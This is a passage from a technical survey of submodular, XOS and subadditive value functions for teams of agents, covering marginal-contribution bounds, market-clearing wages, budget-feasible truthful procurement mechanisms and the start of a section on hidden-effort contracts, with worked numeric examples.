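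In the interpreter example, the profile is (3, 4, 5 + x), where x is the value of the extra client. It is submodular for x = 0, XOS up to x = 1 and subadditive up to x = 2, the same limits as for the original function.

A function and its profile do not always belong to the same class. In the museum catalogue, the singles are worth 4, 3 and 3, the pairs 4, 4 and 6, and the full team 6. The profile is (3⅓, 4⅔, 6), with marginal contributions of 3⅓, 1⅓ and 1⅓. These never increase, so the profile is submodular, but the function is not. A profile that violates a class's condition proves that f lies outside the class, but f may still lie outside it when the profile satisfies the condition.

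If f is XOS, its profile is XOS too, so by the chord property f̄(k) is at least k/n of the value of the full team. For example, a randomly chosen third of the agents is worth, on average, at least a third of the full team's value, however unequal the agents are. Subadditivity does not guarantee this. With x = 2, a random pair of interpreters is worth 4 on average, less than two thirds of the full team's 7.

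The profile gives a second reason to use symmetric functions for crowd work. A buyer who cannot tell the workers apart and takes k of them at random gets an expected value of f̄(k), even if some workers are far better than others. The profile may be nearly useless to a buyer who can choose the workers. In Feige's example, the hidden group is worth about ten times as much as the average team of its size.

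### Describing an instance in log n bits

Asking for the value of a set of agents generally takes n bits, one for each of the n agents to mark whether they are in the set. If the function is symmetric, it is enough to give the size of the set, which takes about log₂ n bits. With a million agents, that is about 20 bits instead of a million. If all agents have the same cost, one more number describes the costs.

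When only team size counts, the standard for a fast algorithm changes. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the length of its input. Aharoni and colleagues therefore require their algorithms for symmetric agents to run in time polynomial in log n, as in earlier work on auctions of identical items. An algorithm that asks for all the values f(1), …, f(n) is too slow by this standard, because n is exponential in log n. With a million agents, it makes a million queries, while log n is only about 20. By the older standard, polynomial in n, symmetric problems are easy. Even a demand query takes only n value queries, because the best team of each size k consists of the k cheapest agents, which leaves n teams to compare. If f is submodular, bisection cuts this to about log n queries.

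With so few queries, an algorithm has to assume the class of f without checking it. Suppose f(k) = k for every k except one unknown size of at least two, where the value is half a unit higher. A team of that size is worth more than the value of one member alone plus the value of the rest of the team, so f is not even subadditive. At every other size f matches an additive function, so ruling out such an exception requires querying every size from two to n.

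## How much can one more agent add?

A buyer deciding whether to enlarge a team needs to know how much the next agent would add. If the value function is submodular, the next agent adds no more than the last one did. If it is XOS, the next agent can add more, but the team members' combined contributions are still limited.

### The sum-of-marginals bound

Take a team T and one of its members i. The marginal contribution of i to the rest of T is f(i | T∖{i}) = f(T) − f(T∖{i}), which is the value the team would lose if i left. If f is XOS, then for every group S inside T,

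Σ_{i∈S} f(i | T∖{i}) ≤ f(S).

The losses from removing each member of S individually therefore add up to no more than S could produce alone. Dütting and colleagues prove this bound, which generalises a well-known property of submodular functions, and cite a lemma in Fu, Kleinberg and Lavi (2012), *Conditional equilibrium outcomes via ascending price processes with applications to combinatorial auctions*.

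The proof uses the supporting additive function a of f on T, which equals f on T and exceeds f on no set.

1. Since f(T) = a(T) and f(T∖{i}) ≥ a(T∖{i}), the contribution f(i | T∖{i}) is at most a(T) − a(T∖{i}). That difference is aᵢ, the credit that a gives to agent i.
2. Adding up over S gives at most a(S), and a(S) is at most f(S).

In the interpreter example with x = 1, the full team is worth 6. The team would lose 1 without Ines, 2 without Tom and 3 without Ruth, and these losses add up to exactly 6. With x = 2, where the function is not XOS, the losses are 2, 3 and 4. They add up to 9, but the team is worth only 7, so the bound fails.

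Vondrák (2010), in *A note on concentration of submodular functions*, proves the case S = T from fractional covers instead. In a team of k agents, take the k smaller teams that each lack one member, and give each a weight of 1/(k−1). Every agent belongs to k−1 of them, so they cover T, and

f(T) ≤ (1/(k−1)) · Σ_{i∈T} f(T∖{i}).

Multiplying by k−1 and rearranging gives the bound. The same method works for a smaller group S of size j. We give weight 1/j to S and to each team T∖{i} with i in S. A member of S belongs to S and to j−1 of the teams T∖{i}, while a member of T outside S belongs to all j of them, so each member of T has total weight 1.

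### Why the bound does not define XOS when agents differ

The second proof applies fractional subadditivity to only one family of covers. An XOS function must satisfy the inequality for every cover, so a function might satisfy the bound without being XOS.

*Tight Bounds on Low-degree Spectral Concentration of Submodular and XOS Functions* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2015) gives a function that satisfies the bound whenever S = T but is not even subadditive. Multiplied by 5, its values are 1, 2 and 3 for agents 1, 2 and 3 alone, 3 for agents 1 and 2, 4 for agents 1 and 3, 3 for agents 2 and 3, and 5 for all three. The agents' contributions to the full team are 2, 1 and 2, which add up to 5, as the bound allows. Subadditivity fails because agent 1 alone is worth 1 and agents 2 and 3 together are worth 3, which is less than 5 in total.

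The bound for smaller groups S does exclude this example, because agent 1 adds 2 to the value of the other two but is worth only 1 alone. With three agents, the full bound is equivalent to XOS. A monotone function on three agents is XOS if it satisfies the conditions for splits into separate groups and for the cover by three half-weighted pairs, and the bound guarantees both.

The equivalence fails with four agents. Suppose a repair firm employs two plumbers and two electricians, and has one plumbing job and one electrical job a day, each worth 1. It also earns a retainer of ½ if all four are on call. A crew from one trade is worth 1, a crew of two or three with both trades is worth 2, and the full crew is worth 2½.

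Each person adds ½ to the full crew, so the individual contributions sum to 1 for any two people, 1½ for any three and 2 for all four, never more than the group's own value. In a crew of three, the person without a colleague from the same trade adds 1 and the others add nothing. In a mixed pair, each person adds 1 and the pair is worth 2. The bound therefore holds for every S and T. The plumbers are worth 1 and the electricians 1, but together they are worth 2½, so the function is not subadditive and cannot be XOS.

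### With identical agents, the bound is the definition

If f is symmetric, every member of a team of k contributes m(k), and the bound with S = T becomes

k·m(k) ≤ f(k).

Replacing m(k) by f(k) − f(k−1) and rearranging gives, for k of at least 2,

k·f(k) − k·f(k−1) ≤ f(k) ⟺ (k−1)·f(k) ≤ k·f(k−1) ⟺ f(k)/k ≤ f(k−1)/(k−1).

The last inequality holds for every k exactly when the average value per agent never rises, which for a symmetric function is equivalent to being XOS. Smaller groups S add no further constraints. For a group of j agents, the bound is j·m(k) ≤ f(j), which follows from the case S = T because the average value f(j)/j of a smaller team is at least f(k)/k.

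Aharoni and colleagues call m(k) ≤ f(k)/k the "marginals property" of symmetric XOS functions. They note that only a weaker version holds when agents differ, in which at least one member of every team adds no more than the average value per member. Others may add more, as Ruth does when she adds 3 to an interpreter team that averages 2 per member.

The bound still limits how many members can add a lot. In an XOS team worth 100, at most ten people can each add 10 or more. In any XOS team with positive value, at most half the members can each add twice the team's average value per member or more. A principal who pays members shares of the value needs each of them to add enough, so the bound also limits the size of the team she can afford.

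### Caps on the next agent

For a symmetric subadditive function, f(k) ≤ f(k−1) + f(1), so the amount the k-th agent adds, m(k), is at most f(1), the value of one agent alone. Dütting and colleagues use the corresponding fact for agents who differ, that agent i adds at most f({i}) to any team. For k ≥ 2, f(1) is at most f(k−1), so the k-th agent also adds no more than the value of the rest of the team, and m(k) is at most half of f(k).

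Suppose that the ten agents from the earlier example, who are worth 100 together, add 18, 16, 14, 12, 10, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 in turn. For each class, the last column of the table gives the most that an eleventh agent could add.

| Class | Cap on m(k), for k ≥ 2 | Largest possible fraction of f(k) | Eleventh agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submodular | m(k−1), the previous contribution | 1/k | 4 |
| XOS | f(k−1)/(k−1), the average so far | 1/k | 10 |
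| Subadditive | f(1), the first agent's value | 1/2 | 18 |

Under the XOS cap, the eleventh agent can add up to 10, which is two and a half times as much as the tenth added. If the eleventh does add 10, the twelfth can also add up to 10.

With a subadditive function, the contributions of additional agents can fall and then return to their starting level. If the eleventh agent adds 18, the twelfth can add 16 and the thirteenth 14, and the whole sequence can repeat for as long as there are agents. This would happen in a firm that opens a second, identical site as soon as the first has ten people. To check that such a function is subadditive, we can split each of two teams into full sites and a remainder. The values of the full sites add up exactly. Combining the remainders can't increase their total value, because contributions fall within a site.

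Submodular and XOS functions have different caps in the second column but the same entry in the third. In both classes, the k-th agent adds at most 1/k of the total. Additive functions are submodular and reach this limit at every size, so submodularity alone does not give a tighter bound.

### A last agent who adds as much as the first

The subadditive cap is not just an artefact of a weak proof. Take again the function in which only the full team is worth more than a single agent:

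f(k) = 1 for k from 1 to n−1, and f(n) = 2.

For example, a small shop with n staff might earn 1 whenever at least one person is there to open it, and win a prize of 1 if the whole staff completes a safety course. The value function is subadditive because any two non-empty groups are worth at least 1 each, and no group is worth more than 2. The first person adds 1, the next n−2 add nothing, and the last adds 1.

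The prize is lost if any one employee skips the course, so each employee contributes 1 to the full team. These contributions add up to n·m(n) = n, although f(n) = 2. With 100 employees, the sum is 50 times the value of the team, because it includes the same prize once for every employee.

No symmetric subadditive function on n agents can do worse, because m(n) is at most f(n)/2 and so n·m(n) is at most (n/2)·f(n). An XOS function can also stay flat and then jump, but only by a small amount. If f(k) = 1 up to n−1, the last agent can add at most 1/(n−1), because n·m(n) ≤ f(n). With 100 employees, the prize could be worth at most about 0.01, compared with 1 under subadditivity and 0 under submodularity.

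The prize also makes the employees' contributions depend heavily on each other. An employee adds 1 if everyone else is present, but nothing if one colleague is missing. Feldman and Vondrák limit such interactions for XOS functions. For each ordered pair of members i and j of a team S, they consider the change in i's marginal contribution when j joins the other members, and they prove that the squares of these changes add up to at most 5·f(S)². In the shop every pair has a change of 1, so the sum is n(n−1). Since f(n) = 2, the limit is 20, and the sum exceeds it when the shop has six or more employees.

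### When the team is random

The bound also holds on average when the buyer does not know who will turn up. Suppose agent i works with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and let A be the random team that results. *Online Multi-Agent Contracts* (2026) contains a proof that for an XOS function

E[f(A)] ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ · E[f(A₋ᵢ ∪ {i}) − f(A₋ᵢ)],

where A₋ᵢ is the random team without agent i. The proof applies the bound with S = T = A to every team that could turn up, and then takes the average. Agent i's attendance is independent of who else comes, so the probability pᵢ can be taken out of the expectation.

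For example, suppose each of the three interpreters is free with probability ½ on a given day, and x = 1. The average value over the eight possible teams is 27/8, or about 3.4. If free, Ines adds ¾ on average, Tom 1¾ and Ruth 2¾. Half their sum is about 2.6, which is less than 3.4.

Vondrák uses the bound to show that the value of a random team is concentrated around its mean. If no agent adds more than 1 and agents join the team independently, the standard deviation of an XOS team's value is at most on the order of the square root of its mean, however many agents there are. This follows from a theorem of Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart about "self-bounding" functions, which satisfy the bound with S = T and have marginal contributions between 0 and 1. The probability that the value falls below its mean μ by a fraction δ or more is at most e^(−δ²μ/2).

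He also shows that this fails for subadditive functions. His example is a symmetric function on 10,000 agents. Its value rises by 1 per agent up to 100, stays there until the team has 4,950 members, rises by 1 per agent again to 200 at 5,050 members, and then stays at 200. A team of 5,000 is worth 150, and each of its members adds 1, so their contributions add up to 5,000.

If each agent turns up with probability ½, the team size has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50. The value is then 100 about one time in six, 200 about one time in six, and about 150 on average. For an XOS function with the same mean and the same limit of 1 on each agent's contribution, the probability of a value of 100 or less would be at most about 1 in 4,000. A buyer who relies on random attendance can therefore count on roughly the average value if the function is XOS, but may get much more or much less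 if it is only subadditive.

### Within a factor of 2 of a concave function

The factor of 2 that Ezra and colleagues proved for symmetric subadditive functions applies to the shop's prize. Counting the groups in their argument more carefully gives a slightly better factor that depends on the team's size.

Fix a team size s. A team of t agents splits into at most 1 + (t−1)/s groups of size s or smaller. Each group is worth at most f(s), so subadditivity gives

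f(t) ≤ (1 + (t−1)/s) · f(s) for every t ≥ 1.

The right-hand side is a straight line in t that is at least zero at t = 0, so it lies on or above the whole graph of f. The least concave function above f therefore cannot rise above this line, which has height (2 − 1/s)·f(s) at t = s. The factor 2 − 1/s is 1 for a single agent, 1½ for a team of two and 1.9 for a team of ten.

XOS functions can come as close to this limit as subadditive ones. Take f(k) = max(s, k) for k ≥ 1, as in the forklift example with s = 10. The least concave function above it runs in a straight line from the value s at size 1 to the value n at size n. At size s its height is

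s + (s−1)(n−s)/(n−1),

which approaches 2s − 1 as n grows, and 2s − 1 is exactly (2 − 1/s)·s. So the XOS condition does not bring a symmetric function any closer to concavity in the worst case, although it cuts the largest possible contribution of the k-th agent from half of the team's value to a fraction 1/k.

Without symmetry, subadditive and XOS functions can differ by up to a logarithmic factor. Earlier work on simultaneous auctions lost this factor when it extended constant guarantees from XOS to subadditive bidders. According to *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012), any analysis that relies on approximating subadditive functions by XOS functions must lose it, so a better guarantee requires a direct argument for subadditive bidders.

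### Close in value, far apart in contributions

Without the prize, the shop is worth 1 with any number of employees. *Two-Price Equilibrium* (2021) lists this as the symmetric form of a unit-demand function, which is submodular. The value with the prize is at most twice as high, but the n-th employee adds half of the total with the prize and nothing without it.

The bound can still fail with a smaller factor. Suppose the prize is worth only 0.01, so that the two functions never differ by more than 1 per cent. Each employee still adds 0.01 to the full team. With 200 employees, these contributions add up to 2, but the team is worth 1.01. For any prize ε > 0, the bound fails with more than 1 + 1/ε employees.

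An agent's marginal contribution is the difference between the team's value with and without that agent, and these two values may be almost equal. In a team of 100, a typical contribution is about 1 per cent of the total, so an error of 1 per cent in either value can double the estimated contribution or reduce it to zero.

One can also work out how much closeness is enough. Suppose g is a symmetric XOS function and f lies between g and (1 + ε)·g at every size. Then

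m(k) = f(k) − f(k−1) ≤ (1+ε)·g(k) − g(k−1) ≤ (1/k + ε)·g(k) ≤ (1/k + ε)·f(k).

The middle step uses the cap on the k-th contribution under g. If ε is much smaller than 1/k, the cap for f is close to the XOS cap. But with ε = 0.05 and a team of 100, it is 6 per cent of the team's value instead of 1 per cent. So a buyer who has estimated every team's value to within 5 per cent, and found that the estimates fit an XOS function, still knows very little about what the last member of a large team adds, despite knowing the team's total value fairly well.

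This may not matter much to a buyer who cares only about total value. Dütting and colleagues observe that guarantees in combinatorial auctions tend to weaken gradually as the value functions move away from a well-behaved class. But payments for hidden effort depend on marginal contributions, and the same authors prove that a principal making such payments can lose a factor that grows with the number of agents, even when the value function is within a constant factor of a submodular one.

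## How do the classes help a buyer who can verify the work?

A buyer who can check who did the work can pay each person for it directly. This is simpler than hidden effort, where she sees only the result. She still has to decide how many people to hire and what to pay them, and the class of f affects both decisions.

### Hiring at a posted wage

Suppose every agent will work for a wage w. With a symmetric value function, the buyer chooses the team size k that maximizes f(k) − wk. If the agents ask different prices, she answers the demand query described earlier by sorting the prices and checking each possible team size, including zero.

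If f is submodular, the scan can stop at the first agent who adds less than his price, because later agents add no more and cost at least as much. In the earlier example, ten agents add 18, 16, 14, 12, 10, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. At a wage of 9 the buyer hires five, because the fifth adds 10 and the sixth only 8. Any wage between 8 and 10 gives the same team. In general, k is a best size at every wage between m(k+1) and m(k), so every team size has a wage that produces it. If m(k+1) = m(k), the only such wage makes several sizes equally good, and the buyer has to choose k from among them.

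The forklift team with values (2, 2, 3) behaves differently. At a wage of 0.4, the first worker brings a surplus of 1.6, the second loses 0.4 and the third gains 0.6. A buyer who stops at the first loss gets 1.6, while hiring all three workers would give her 1.8. Below a wage of 0.5 she does best with three workers, and between 0.5 and 2 with one. At exactly 0.5 both sizes give her 1.5. She never does best with two workers at a positive wage, because the second adds no value to the first.

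A size k is a best choice at wage w if f(j) ≤ f(k) + w(j − k) for every other size j. This means that a straight line of slope w through the point for k lies on or above the graph. Such a line exists exactly when the graph touches, at k, the string stretched over it. For the forklift team, the string passes above size two, so no wage makes two a best choice. In the ten-agent XOS example whose values run from 112 to 220, the string touches the graph only at zero, one and ten agents, so demand drops from ten to one as the wage rises past 12.

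### Wages that clear the market

The missing sizes cause problems when several firms compete for a fixed number of workers. A wage clears the market if every firm gets a team it would choose at that wage and, when the wage is positive, every worker is hired.

With identical workers and submodular firms, such a wage always exists. Suppose there are four workers and two firms, and successive workers add 9, 6 and 2 at one firm and 8, 5 and 1 at the other. The four highest contributions are 9, 8, 6 and 5, and at any wage between 2 and 5 each firm hires two workers. The same method works for any number of firms, because each firm's highest contributions come from the first workers it hires.

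Suppose three workers can work for the forklift firm or for a second firm with one vacancy worth 0.8. Below a wage of 0.5 the two firms together want four workers, and just above it they want two. At exactly 0.5 they want either two or four, so no single wage clears the market. Paying the workers different wages does not help, because market-clearing wages always support an assignment with the highest total value, which here puts all three workers at the forklift firm for a value of 3. That firm keeps all three only if every two of them cost at most 1 together, so at least one worker earns 0.5 or less, and the second firm would want to hire that worker too.

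When workers differ, submodularity is not enough either, and gross substitutes is the condition that guarantees market-clearing wages. Take the depot with a 4-tonne limit, two 2-tonne drivers and one 4-tonne driver, and suppose a second firm would pay up to 1.5 for one small driver and a third firm up to 2 for the large one. The best assignment gives the depot both small drivers and the third firm the large one, for a total of 6. Each small driver must then earn at least 1.5, or the second firm would hire him, so the pair costs the depot at least 3. The large driver earns at most 2 and can carry the same load, so the depot would rather hire him, and no wages clear the market.

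### A fixed budget and private costs

So far the buyer has known each worker's cost, but usually only the worker knows it, and he may overstate it. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) introduced the problem of a buyer who hires such workers with a fixed budget B. She asks each worker to state his cost, then follows a published rule to decide whom to hire and what to pay. The rule is **truthful** if stating the true cost is each worker's best strategy whatever the others state, and **budget-feasible** if the payments never exceed B. Its approximation factor compares the value of the hired team with that of the best team a buyer who knew all the costs could afford.

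Myerson characterized every deterministic truthful rule of this kind. A worker who gets the job must still get it if he states a lower cost, and his pay must be the highest cost he could have stated and still got the job. The budget therefore limits these threshold payments, not the costs. In one of Singer's examples, all workers are equally valuable, and all are cheap except one, whose cost equals the whole budget B. The standard truthful auction, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, hires all the cheap workers and pays each of them B.

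With complements, every truthful rule may do badly. In the clinic, the surgeon alone is worth 1 and the surgeon and anaesthetist together are worth 10. A deterministic rule that guarantees more than a tenth of the best value must hire both whenever their costs together fit the budget. If both costs are close to zero, either could have asked for nearly B and still been hired, so the buyer must pay them nearly 2B in total, which exceeds the budget. Singer's example is a corkscrew and many bottles of wine that are worthless without it. A rule with any guarantee must always buy the corkscrew, so its owner can claim the entire budget, and the loss grows with the number of bottles.

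### The proportional-share rule

For symmetric submodular functions, Singer gives a simple rule:

1. Sort the stated costs so that c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ.
2. Find the largest k for which c_k ≤ B/k.
3. Hire the k cheapest workers and pay each of them the smaller of B/k and c_{k+1}. If k = n, pay B/k.

Suppose the budget is 100 and six workers have costs of 5, 10, 20, 30, 35 and 60.

| Place k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
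|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 60 |
| Equal share B/k | 100 | 50 | 33.3 | 25 | 20 | 16.7 |

The third worker's cost is below an equal share and the fourth's is above it, so the rule hires three workers. It pays each of them 30, the fourth worker's cost, and spends 90 in total. A buyer who knew the costs could have hired five workers for exactly 100.

The payments fit the budget because k people each get at most B/k. They also cover the workers' costs, since nobody in the team costs more than c_k, which is at most B/k and at most c_{k+1}. We still need to show that the pay, θ, is the highest cost at which a worker keeps the job.

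- Suppose a team member states any cost up to θ. The same k workers are still the cheapest, none of them exceeds B/k, and the next cost is still above B/(k+1). The rule hires the same team at the same pay.
- Suppose he states more than θ. If this is also more than c_{k+1}, he drops to place k+1 or later, where the share is at most B/(k+1). His stated cost is above that, because c_{k+1} already was. If he stays ahead of worker k+1, he is in place k with a cost above B/k. In both cases the workers behind him state at least as much and face smaller shares, so the rule stops before it reaches him.

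A team member therefore cannot change his pay without losing the job. Someone outside the team could get in by understating his cost, but he would be paid the highest cost he could report and still get the job. His true cost is at least that much, so he would gain nothing.

Singer remarks that a worker can gain by misstating his cost if the rule always pays B/k to each of the k workers it hires. Suppose B = 100 and two workers have costs of 60 and 70. The rule hires only the first, because 70 is more than B/2 = 50, and pays him 70. If it paid him 100, the second worker could claim a cost of 55, take the job and earn 100 for work that costs him 70.

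### Why the rule gets at least half

Let ℓ be the largest number of workers that a buyer who knew the costs could afford. The rule hires k workers, so c_{k+1} and every later cost are above B/(k+1). If ℓ were 2k + 1 or more, the ℓ cheapest workers would include the k + 1 workers in places k+1 to 2k+1, who alone would cost more than B. So ℓ is at most 2k.

Singer concludes that the factor is 2 for symmetric submodular functions. The same counting argument gives that factor for every symmetric subadditive function. The ℓ affordable workers split into two groups of at most k, each worth at most f(k), so f(ℓ) ≤ 2f(k). This step does not require contributions or averages to fall.

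The narrower classes can still do better in particular cases. If f is XOS, the chord property makes f(k) at least k/ℓ of f(ℓ), so the buyer in the example keeps at least three fifths of the value she could have had with full knowledge. With the ten-agent sequence above, she keeps 48 out of 70. If f is only subadditive, she may keep just half. For example, suppose the shop that wins a prize of 1 when its whole staff completes a safety course has five employees, the five cheapest workers in the example. The rule hires three of them, so the buyer loses the prize.

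No deterministic truthful rule can guarantee the shop more than half, for any number of employees n ≥ 2. Such a rule would have to hire everyone whenever the costs add up to a total C ≤ B. Each employee could then raise his stated cost by B − C and still be hired, so the payments would come to C + n(B − C), which exceeds B whenever C < B.

Singer proves that the factor also cannot go below 2 when each worker is worth 1. Suppose every worker costs slightly more than half the budget. The rule must hire someone, or its factor would be infinite. If that worker's cost falls to almost nothing, he keeps the job and is still paid more than half the budget, so too little is left to hire anyone else. A buyer who knew the costs could hire him and one other worker.

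Randomisation does not remove this limit. *On the Approximability of Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Chen, Gravin and Lu, 2010) gives an example with two workers, each worth 1, whose costs add up to exactly B. Suppose B = 100 and a deterministic truthful rule hires both workers at costs (30, 70) and also at (60, 40). At (60, 70) it can afford only one of them. If it picks the first, he could also claim 60 when the true costs are (30, 70) and still be hired. The rule must therefore pay him at least 60 there, which leaves at most 40 for a colleague who needs 70. If it picks the second, the same problem arises at (60, 40). So a deterministic truthful rule can hire both workers at no more than one split of the budget. When many splits are equally likely, it almost always hires at most one worker, although it could afford both. A random choice among such rules does no better on average.

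Singer also shows that fair rules cannot differ much from proportional sharing. He considers budget-feasible rules that ignore the workers' names and under which a worker who lowers his price never causes a colleague to lose the job. If such a rule hires s workers, none of them costs more than B/s. Suppose one did. If everyone in the team lowered their stated cost to the cheapest member's level, they would all keep their jobs. They would then be interchangeable, so each could have asked for the expensive member's price and still been hired, and the rule would owe s people more than B/s each. So the s-th cheapest worker costs at most B/s, which means that s is at most k and the rule never hires more people than the proportional-share rule.

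The factor of 2 depends on comparing rules with a buyer who can hire only whole workers. *Optimal Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Additive Valuations* (2019) compares them with a buyer who can also hire a fraction of a worker. Under that comparison, no deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 3, even with only three workers worth 1 each.

### When the agents differ

For identical agents, the proportional-share rule gives a factor of 2 in all four complement-free classes. When agents differ, the classes separate.

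| Class | Best known factor when agents differ |
|---|---|
| Additive | 3, or 2 with randomisation |
| Submodular | 3.798 |
| XOS | a constant (768 in the first proof) |
| Subadditive | order of log log n in polynomial time, a constant with unlimited computation |

Even additive functions are harder when agents have unequal values. Chen and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule achieves a factor below 1 + √2 (about 2.41) when three agents are worth √2, 1 and 1.

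For submodular functions, Singer ranks agents one at a time, each time choosing the agent who adds the most value per unit of cost to those already ranked. The rule hires agent i as long as his cost is at most B times his contribution divided by the value of the team so far. This works much as before for additive functions, but not in general, because an agent's contribution depends on his place in the ranking, which depends on the cost he states.

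Chen and colleagues solve this by running the ranking with half the budget. They prove that no team member could have asked for more than B·mᵢ/f(S) and still got the job, where mᵢ is the value he added when he joined the team S. These added values sum to f(S), so the payments total at most B. The ranking can still miss a very valuable agent who costs nearly the whole budget. Taking the better of that agent and the ranked team would not be truthful, because his stated cost affects the ranked team. So their rule hires the most valuable agent for B with probability 2/5 and uses the ranking otherwise. Its factor is 5e/(e−1), about 7.91, compared with more than 100 for Singer's first rule.

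Later work reduced this further, much of it using clock auctions, in which the buyer's offers fall over time and agents leave when the offer no longer covers their cost. *Repeated Descent* (Charalampopoulos, Fotakis and Tolias, 2026) lists the best factors as 4.45 for deterministic rules and 4.3 for randomised ones, but *Compensation Design* (2026) reports 3.798 for a deterministic clock auction by Han and Lu (2025).

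For XOS functions, Singer shows that any guarantee much better than a factor of √n takes exponentially many value queries, even if all costs are public. Bei, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Budget Feasible Mechanism Design*, use demand queries to get a constant factor. Their rule puts each agent into a test group with probability one half and finds the best affordable team within that group. Nobody in the test group is hired, but the value of that team shows roughly how much the budget can buy. The rule then asks a demand query about the other agents, with prices proportional to their stated costs, and receives a set S. The supporting additive function of S gives each member a fixed credit, and a rule for additive functions uses these credits to choose the final team. An agent in S cannot change S by stating a lower cost, which keeps the combined rule truthful. Half of the time, the rule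 instead hires only the most valuable agent and pays them B.

### Subadditive functions

Dobzinski, Papadimitriou and Singer gave the first rule for subadditive functions in 2011, with a factor of order log² n. They asked whether a constant factor is possible, even with unlimited computation. Bei and colleagues lowered the factor in two ways. In the first, they replace f(S) with the minimum total value of a fractional cover of S. This gives an XOS function, so their XOS rule applies, and the replacement loses a factor of at most order log n.

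The second rule resembles proportional sharing. It again estimates the achievable value from a random half of the agents. Then, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it takes the remaining agents whose cost is at most B/k and searches for a valuable team of at most k of them. It hires the first team whose value passes a fixed fraction of the estimate and pays each member B/k. The rule runs in polynomial time and achieves an approximation factor of order log n / log log n.

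Bei and colleagues also found a constant factor for a buyer who knows the probability distribution of the costs, which implies that one exists for a buyer without this knowledge. Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy (2025), in *An O(log log n)-approximate budget feasible mechanism for subadditive valuations*, explain why with a game. The game uses a valuable set S of agents whose total cost is at most B. The buyer splits her budget into take-it-or-leave-it offers, one for each agent in S, and an opponent chooses the costs. She gets the value of the agents who accept.

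Any fixed split can fail, because the opponent can set one agent's cost to zero and everybody else's slightly above the offer, so that only one agent accepts. Random splits do much better. Suppose first that the buyer knows the distribution from which the opponent draws the costs, and draws her offers independently from the same distribution. Every agent in S has either an offer that is at least his cost or a cost that is at least his offer, so by subadditivity the values of these two groups add up to at least f(S). By symmetry the two groups have the same expected value, so the agents who accept are worth at least f(S)/2 on average. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some random way of making offers then guarantees an expected value of at least f(S)/2 against all possible costs.

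Finding this random split means solving a linear program of exponential size, so the explicit constant-factor rule in *Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* (Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy, 2024) takes exponential time. The 2025 paper gives a faster rule, in which the buyer picks a random subgroup that contains any given agent with probability at most 1/t and spends her whole budget on it. The opponent does not know which subgroup she picked, so on average he has at most 1/t of his budget there. With a good choice of t, the loss is a factor of order log log n, and the rule runs in polynomial time with demand queries. Charalampopoulos and colleagues still gave this as the best factor in June 2026, and nobody has yet found a polynomial-time rule with a constant factor.

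The difficulty disappears under a weaker honesty requirement. *The Effectiveness of Golden Tickets and Wooden Spoons for Budget-Feasible Mechanisms* (de Keijzer, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) requires only that a lie improve neither an agent's best possible outcome nor his worst. For example, if the rule pays an agent the whole budget for some combination of the others' costs, no lie can give him a better best case. Under this condition, a deterministic rule achieves a factor of 2 for every monotone subadditive function, and no deterministic rule does better even for additive ones. Whether the condition is enough in practice depends on how carefully agents reason about what others will state.

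All of these results assume that each seller offers a single item. Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy (2025) prove in *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* that no deterministic rule has a bounded factor if a seller may own several items, even with additive values and costs. One seller may hold most of the value, and the rule may then have to pay him the whole budget for a single item.

### Agents who arrive one at a time

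A buyer often cannot collect all the costs before making offers. On a crowd-work platform, people arrive one by one, see an offer and accept or leave. Charalampopoulos and colleagues study this setting when agents arrive in random order and the buyer learns only whether each one accepts.

The basic method is to offer each agent (B/t)·f(i | T), an amount proportional to the value he would add, where B is the budget, T is the current team and t is a guess at the best achievable value. The payments add up to (B/t)·f(T), so the budget lasts until the team is worth t. If t is too high, the offers are too low and few agents accept. If t is too low, the buyer overpays. One rule starts with a high t, halves it repeatedly until the team has gained enough value, and then returns to the high t. For submodular functions, this rule guarantees a constant factor of 1,046. The factor for the previous constant-factor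 rule that used posted offers was more than 200 times as large.

Rising contributions cause problems for such offers. In the forklift team, the second worker adds nothing and gets an offer of zero, so the buyer never reaches the third. Charalampopoulos and colleagues prove that no online rule avoids this problem for XOS functions in general. In their example, a project can use any one of many groups of agents, and its value is the number of useful agents hired from the best group. Each agent is useful with a small probability, and the budget covers only as many agents as one group contains. With enough groups, some group consists largely of useful agents. A buyer who sees everyone in advance hires that group, but one who must decide as agents arrive cannot tell which group it will be, and gets less value by a factor of order log n / (log log n)². For XOS functions, a constant factor is possible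 if the buyer can collect all the costs first, but not if she has to decide on the spot.

### When unspent money has value

All the factors so far treat the budget as money the buyer is happy to spend. In the example with six workers, she paid 90 for work that cost the workers 35. *From Welfare to Utility* (Eden, Goldner and colleagues, 2026) considers a buyer who can use the remaining money elsewhere and wants to maximise value minus payments. If she knows nothing about the costs, no rule gives a guarantee, even with one worker. If the worker is worth v to her, a truthful rule amounts to a take-it-or-leave-it price, perhaps a random one. When the worker's cost is just below v, the price almost never falls between the two, and the buyer misses nearly all of the small profit she could have made.

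If the buyer knows the distribution of each worker's cost, posted prices guarantee at least a fifth of the best expected profit for additive values and never exceed the budget. Eden and colleagues achieve an approximation factor of 2 + √2, about 3.41, for welfare (the value minus the workers' costs) without knowing the cost distributions. *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions* (2026) studies welfare maximization for submodular functions.

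## What must a principal pay when effort is hidden?

The buyer in the last section pays only for work she can check, but a principal often sees only the result. Suppose a publisher sends a report containing one serious error to several reviewers, who correct a shared draft. She later learns whether the error reached print, but she cannot tell which reviewers read the draft and which approved it without reading it. Economists call this problem hidden effort, or moral hazard. The publisher can still motivate the reviewers by promising each a share of what she earns if the error is gone.

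### The smallest share that makes an agent work

Dütting and colleagues study a model that goes back to Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) and to work that Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan began in 2006. Each agent i either works, bearing a cost cᵢ, or shirks at no cost. The project succeeds or fails, and f(S) is its expected value if the agents in S work. The principal announces what share of the realised value each agent will get, and the agents then decide simultaneously whether to work. An agent receives his share even if he shirked, because the principal can't observe who worked.

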